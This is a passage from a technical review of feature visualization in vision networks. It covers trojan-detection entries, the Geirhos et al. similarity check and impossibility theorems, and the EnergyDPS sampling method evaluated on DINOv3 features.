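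Some of the wrong answers show how a class's ordinary features can hide the planted one. The SNAFUE entry guessed "boxing gloves" for the punching bag and "barrel" for the drum. Boxing gloves plausibly appear with punching bags, and barrels look like drums, so the network may well have learned these features from ordinary photographs. The Prototype Generation team had the same problem. When they maximized the class's output directly, stronger natural features tended to obscure the trojan, so they had to change the objective.

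The two entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with a normal one. The comparison helps separate the planted feature from everything else the class unit responds to, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar network may have no clean copy. TextCAVs also succeeded without any images, so people don't necessarily need a synthesized picture to find a planted feature.

### How the network processes a visualization

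Researchers can rarely plant features in the networks they want to understand. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) propose a check that works on an unaltered network. If a synthesized image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

They tested the 2017 method on the output units of InceptionV1. Output units suit the check because the class label specifies what each one should respond to. For every layer, they recorded all the activations that an image produced and compared them with those of another image by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are among the most active for both. They made three comparisons:

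1. photographs of the same class with one another, as the most that a good visualization could be expected to achieve
2. photographs of different classes, as the level for unrelated images
3. visualizations of a class with photographs of that class

They then rescaled the third result so that 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes and 1 means as similar as photographs of the same class:

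(visualization to photographs − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

For example, if a layer's three correlations, in the order listed, were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the rescaled score would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

The scores stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthesized cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of flowers or pizza do. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

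Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualization may activate the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, differently from a photograph. The low similarity in the middle layers, where earlier researchers had described units for textures and parts of objects, is more serious. An image that activates the "cat" output without activating the usual intermediate units poorly explains how the network gets from a photograph to that output.

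The result covers one method on one network, and a strong prior might well improve the score. Like FID, the check would give a top score to random photographs of cats, and *VITAL* would probably have an advantage because it matches the activations of photographs directly. A bad score is therefore evidence against a visualization, but a good score is only weak evidence that it is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient.

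*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a chosen photograph instead of noise and changes it to raise the unit's activation, so the result resembles both the photograph and the feature. According to the paper, the network processes these images along a natural circuit. Some of the result's content comes from the starting photograph, so viewers need to see the two side by side to tell what changed.

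### What a maximizing image can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what someone could learn from a perfect visualization. They treat the unit as a function f that turns an image into a number, and suppose the viewer knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. They then ask whether the viewer can predict f for a new image.

Take a unit that depends on only two things, the amount of lawn mower and the amount of grass in a photograph, each between 0 and 1. Here are two possible units:

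f₁ = 0.9 × mower + 0.1 × grass

f₂ = 0.1 × mower + 0.9 × grass

Two units both have their highest activation, 1, for an image filled with a mower and grass, and their lowest, 0, for an image with neither, so their visualizations are identical. But a lawn without a mower gives 0.1 for the first unit and 0.9 for the second. The visualization correctly shows that grass raises the activation, but not by how much.

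A viewer who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess halfway between them and be off by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, even for trained neural networks. For any unit, there is another with the same two extreme images for which the prediction is off by at least half the range. Viewers can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

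Adding assumptions about the function helps little. The guarantee still fails for convex functions and for simple weighted sums like the two above. It holds for a weighted sum with only one input, because two known points determine a straight line. If the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, the viewer can still tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

Visualizations can still be informative in practice despite these theorems. Borowski and colleagues' viewers predicted responses well above chance with synthesized images, because trained networks are not worst-case functions and people bring their own knowledge of natural images. The theorems also assume a single image for each extreme, while a varied set of images contains more information. But they do show that better optimization alone can't remove the uncertainty, because it remains even at the true maximum.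 Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone can build a network that classifies photographs normally but produces misleading visualizations. They recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with natural examples.

### A distribution instead of a single image

A single maximizing image says little about how a unit responds elsewhere, so some researchers describe a unit by a whole distribution of images. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) already treated activation maximization as a way of sampling images, with the prior as an explicit term. Zhou and colleagues (2026) take this further with the weighting introduced at the start, which they write as

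q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

Here p is the distribution of natural images, s is the activation, β sets how strongly the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two images. The first is common (p = 0.9) and doesn't activate the unit (s = 0), while the second is rare (p = 0.1) and does (s = 2). With β = 1, the first image's weight is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. The second image's share of the total weight is therefore 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45.

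| β | Share of the first image | Share of the second image | Average activation | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 |

The distance in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. As β rises, the activation increases and the images become less typical of natural photographs. Of all distributions with the same average activation, q is the closest to p. This is what Zhou and colleagues mean when they claim to balance the two aims.

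Activation maximization with −log p as the penalty would show only the most probable image. When β is below about 1.1, this is the first image, which doesn't activate the unit at all; when β is higher, it is the second. Sampling from q with β = 1 shows both in nearly equal numbers. Together, the samples give a viewer some idea of how far the unit has shifted the distribution, which a single image cannot do.

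Zhou and colleagues draw samples for real images with a method they call EnergyDPS, which needs no additional training. A diffusion model, which stands in for p, builds up a picture in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture, calculates the unit's activation for it and shifts the sample slightly in the direction that would raise that activation.

### Tests on DINOv3

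Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen transcoder features with high activations, all from one layer of DINOv3, a vision model from 2025. They adjusted each method so that its images activated a feature about as much as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

Two programs then scored the quality of the images, and six raters (four people and two AI models) judged them without knowing which method had made them. For each feature, the raters saw four images from one method, described what the images had in common and rated from 1 to 4 how clear the shared meaning was.

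| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM measure an image's visual quality without a reference image, and higher is better for both. EnergyDPS clearly has the best QualiCLIP score, but its NRQM score is only slightly higher than DiffExplainer's. The paper's text reverses the NRQM comparison, describing EnergyDPS's score as similar to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's. As with CLIP-IQA, neither score is strong evidence when the images come from a diffusion model.

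The blind ratings are more convincing because an unguided diffusion model would produce four attractive but unrelated pictures, and raters would struggle to find a shared meaning in them. The human raters scored EnergyDPS about a point higher than the other methods, and their descriptions also agreed slightly more. There were only four raters, but with 100 random features, the result is unlikely to depend on a few favourable examples.

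The study shows that EnergyDPS images activate the features strongly and have a clearer shared meaning than those of two earlier methods, but it doesn't show that the features respond to that meaning. The correct description of each feature isn't known, and the raters scored clarity without checking their descriptions against the feature's responses to new photographs. The published ratings don't cover the photographs that most strongly activate the features, so they can't be used to tell whether EnergyDPS images are clearer than natural examples.

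### Whether the generator's contribution can be separated

Görgün and colleagues object that a generator's contribution can't be told apart from the network's, and these tests don't resolve that objection. They consider diffusion models a promising way to make images photorealistic, but warn that such models may add their own artifacts and make the images less faithful.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both a transcoder feature and CLIP's measure of how well the image matched a fixed text. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the text match rose from 4 to 41, and the content changed markedly. Zhou and colleagues use this to criticize methods that bring in text or class labels, but it also shows that very different images can activate a feature about equally. In ordinary EnergyDPS, the diffusion model determines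 which of those images the viewer sees.

The formula has an answer to this, at least in theory. The ratio q(x)/p(x) depends on x only through the activation, so whatever is more common in q than in p is there because of the unit. Unfortunately, "because of the unit" includes everything that tends to accompany what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to lawn mowers and completely ignores grass, and β = 2:

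| Photograph | Share under p | Activation | Share under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 0.09 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Mower indoors | 0.01 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Grass without a mower | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0 | 0.11 |

Grass appears in 29 per cent of natural photographs but in 80 per cent of the images drawn from q, although the unit doesn't respond to it. This happens even with a perfect diffusion model. The ratios show that grass makes no difference, since photographs of mowers became 8.6 times as common both with and without it. But viewers see only a few images, and nearly all the mowers in them will be on lawns.

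The objection therefore applies to EnergyDPS, but also to methods without a generator. Natural examples have the same problem, and so does *VITAL*, because the photographs it matches also show mowers on grass. Görgün and colleagues recognize this for hidden units, giving the example of a unit that detects a bird's beak. In many of its reference photographs, grass in the background may activate other channels. They weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, which should remove the grass if the estimates are right. Zhou and colleagues could try a similar correction, or show viewers pairs of images that differ only in the grass and report the activation for both.

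A natural-image prior can also hide images that strongly activate the unit. If p assigns an image zero probability, it can't appear under q, however strongly it activates the unit. A very improbable image can appear, but its activation has to make up for its low probability. If an intact object is a million times as probable as a cut-up one under p, the cut-up version becomes more common under q only when β times its advantage in activation exceeds log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour plausible-looking images and miss unnatural evidence that influences the model.

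Researchers could measure this effect by repeating the DGN-AM control with EnergyDPS on units trained on cut-up photographs. They could raise β gradually and show viewers the unlabeled images, asking when they start to look cut up. If the images stay intact even at activations typical of the cut-up training photographs, the prior is overriding what the units learned.
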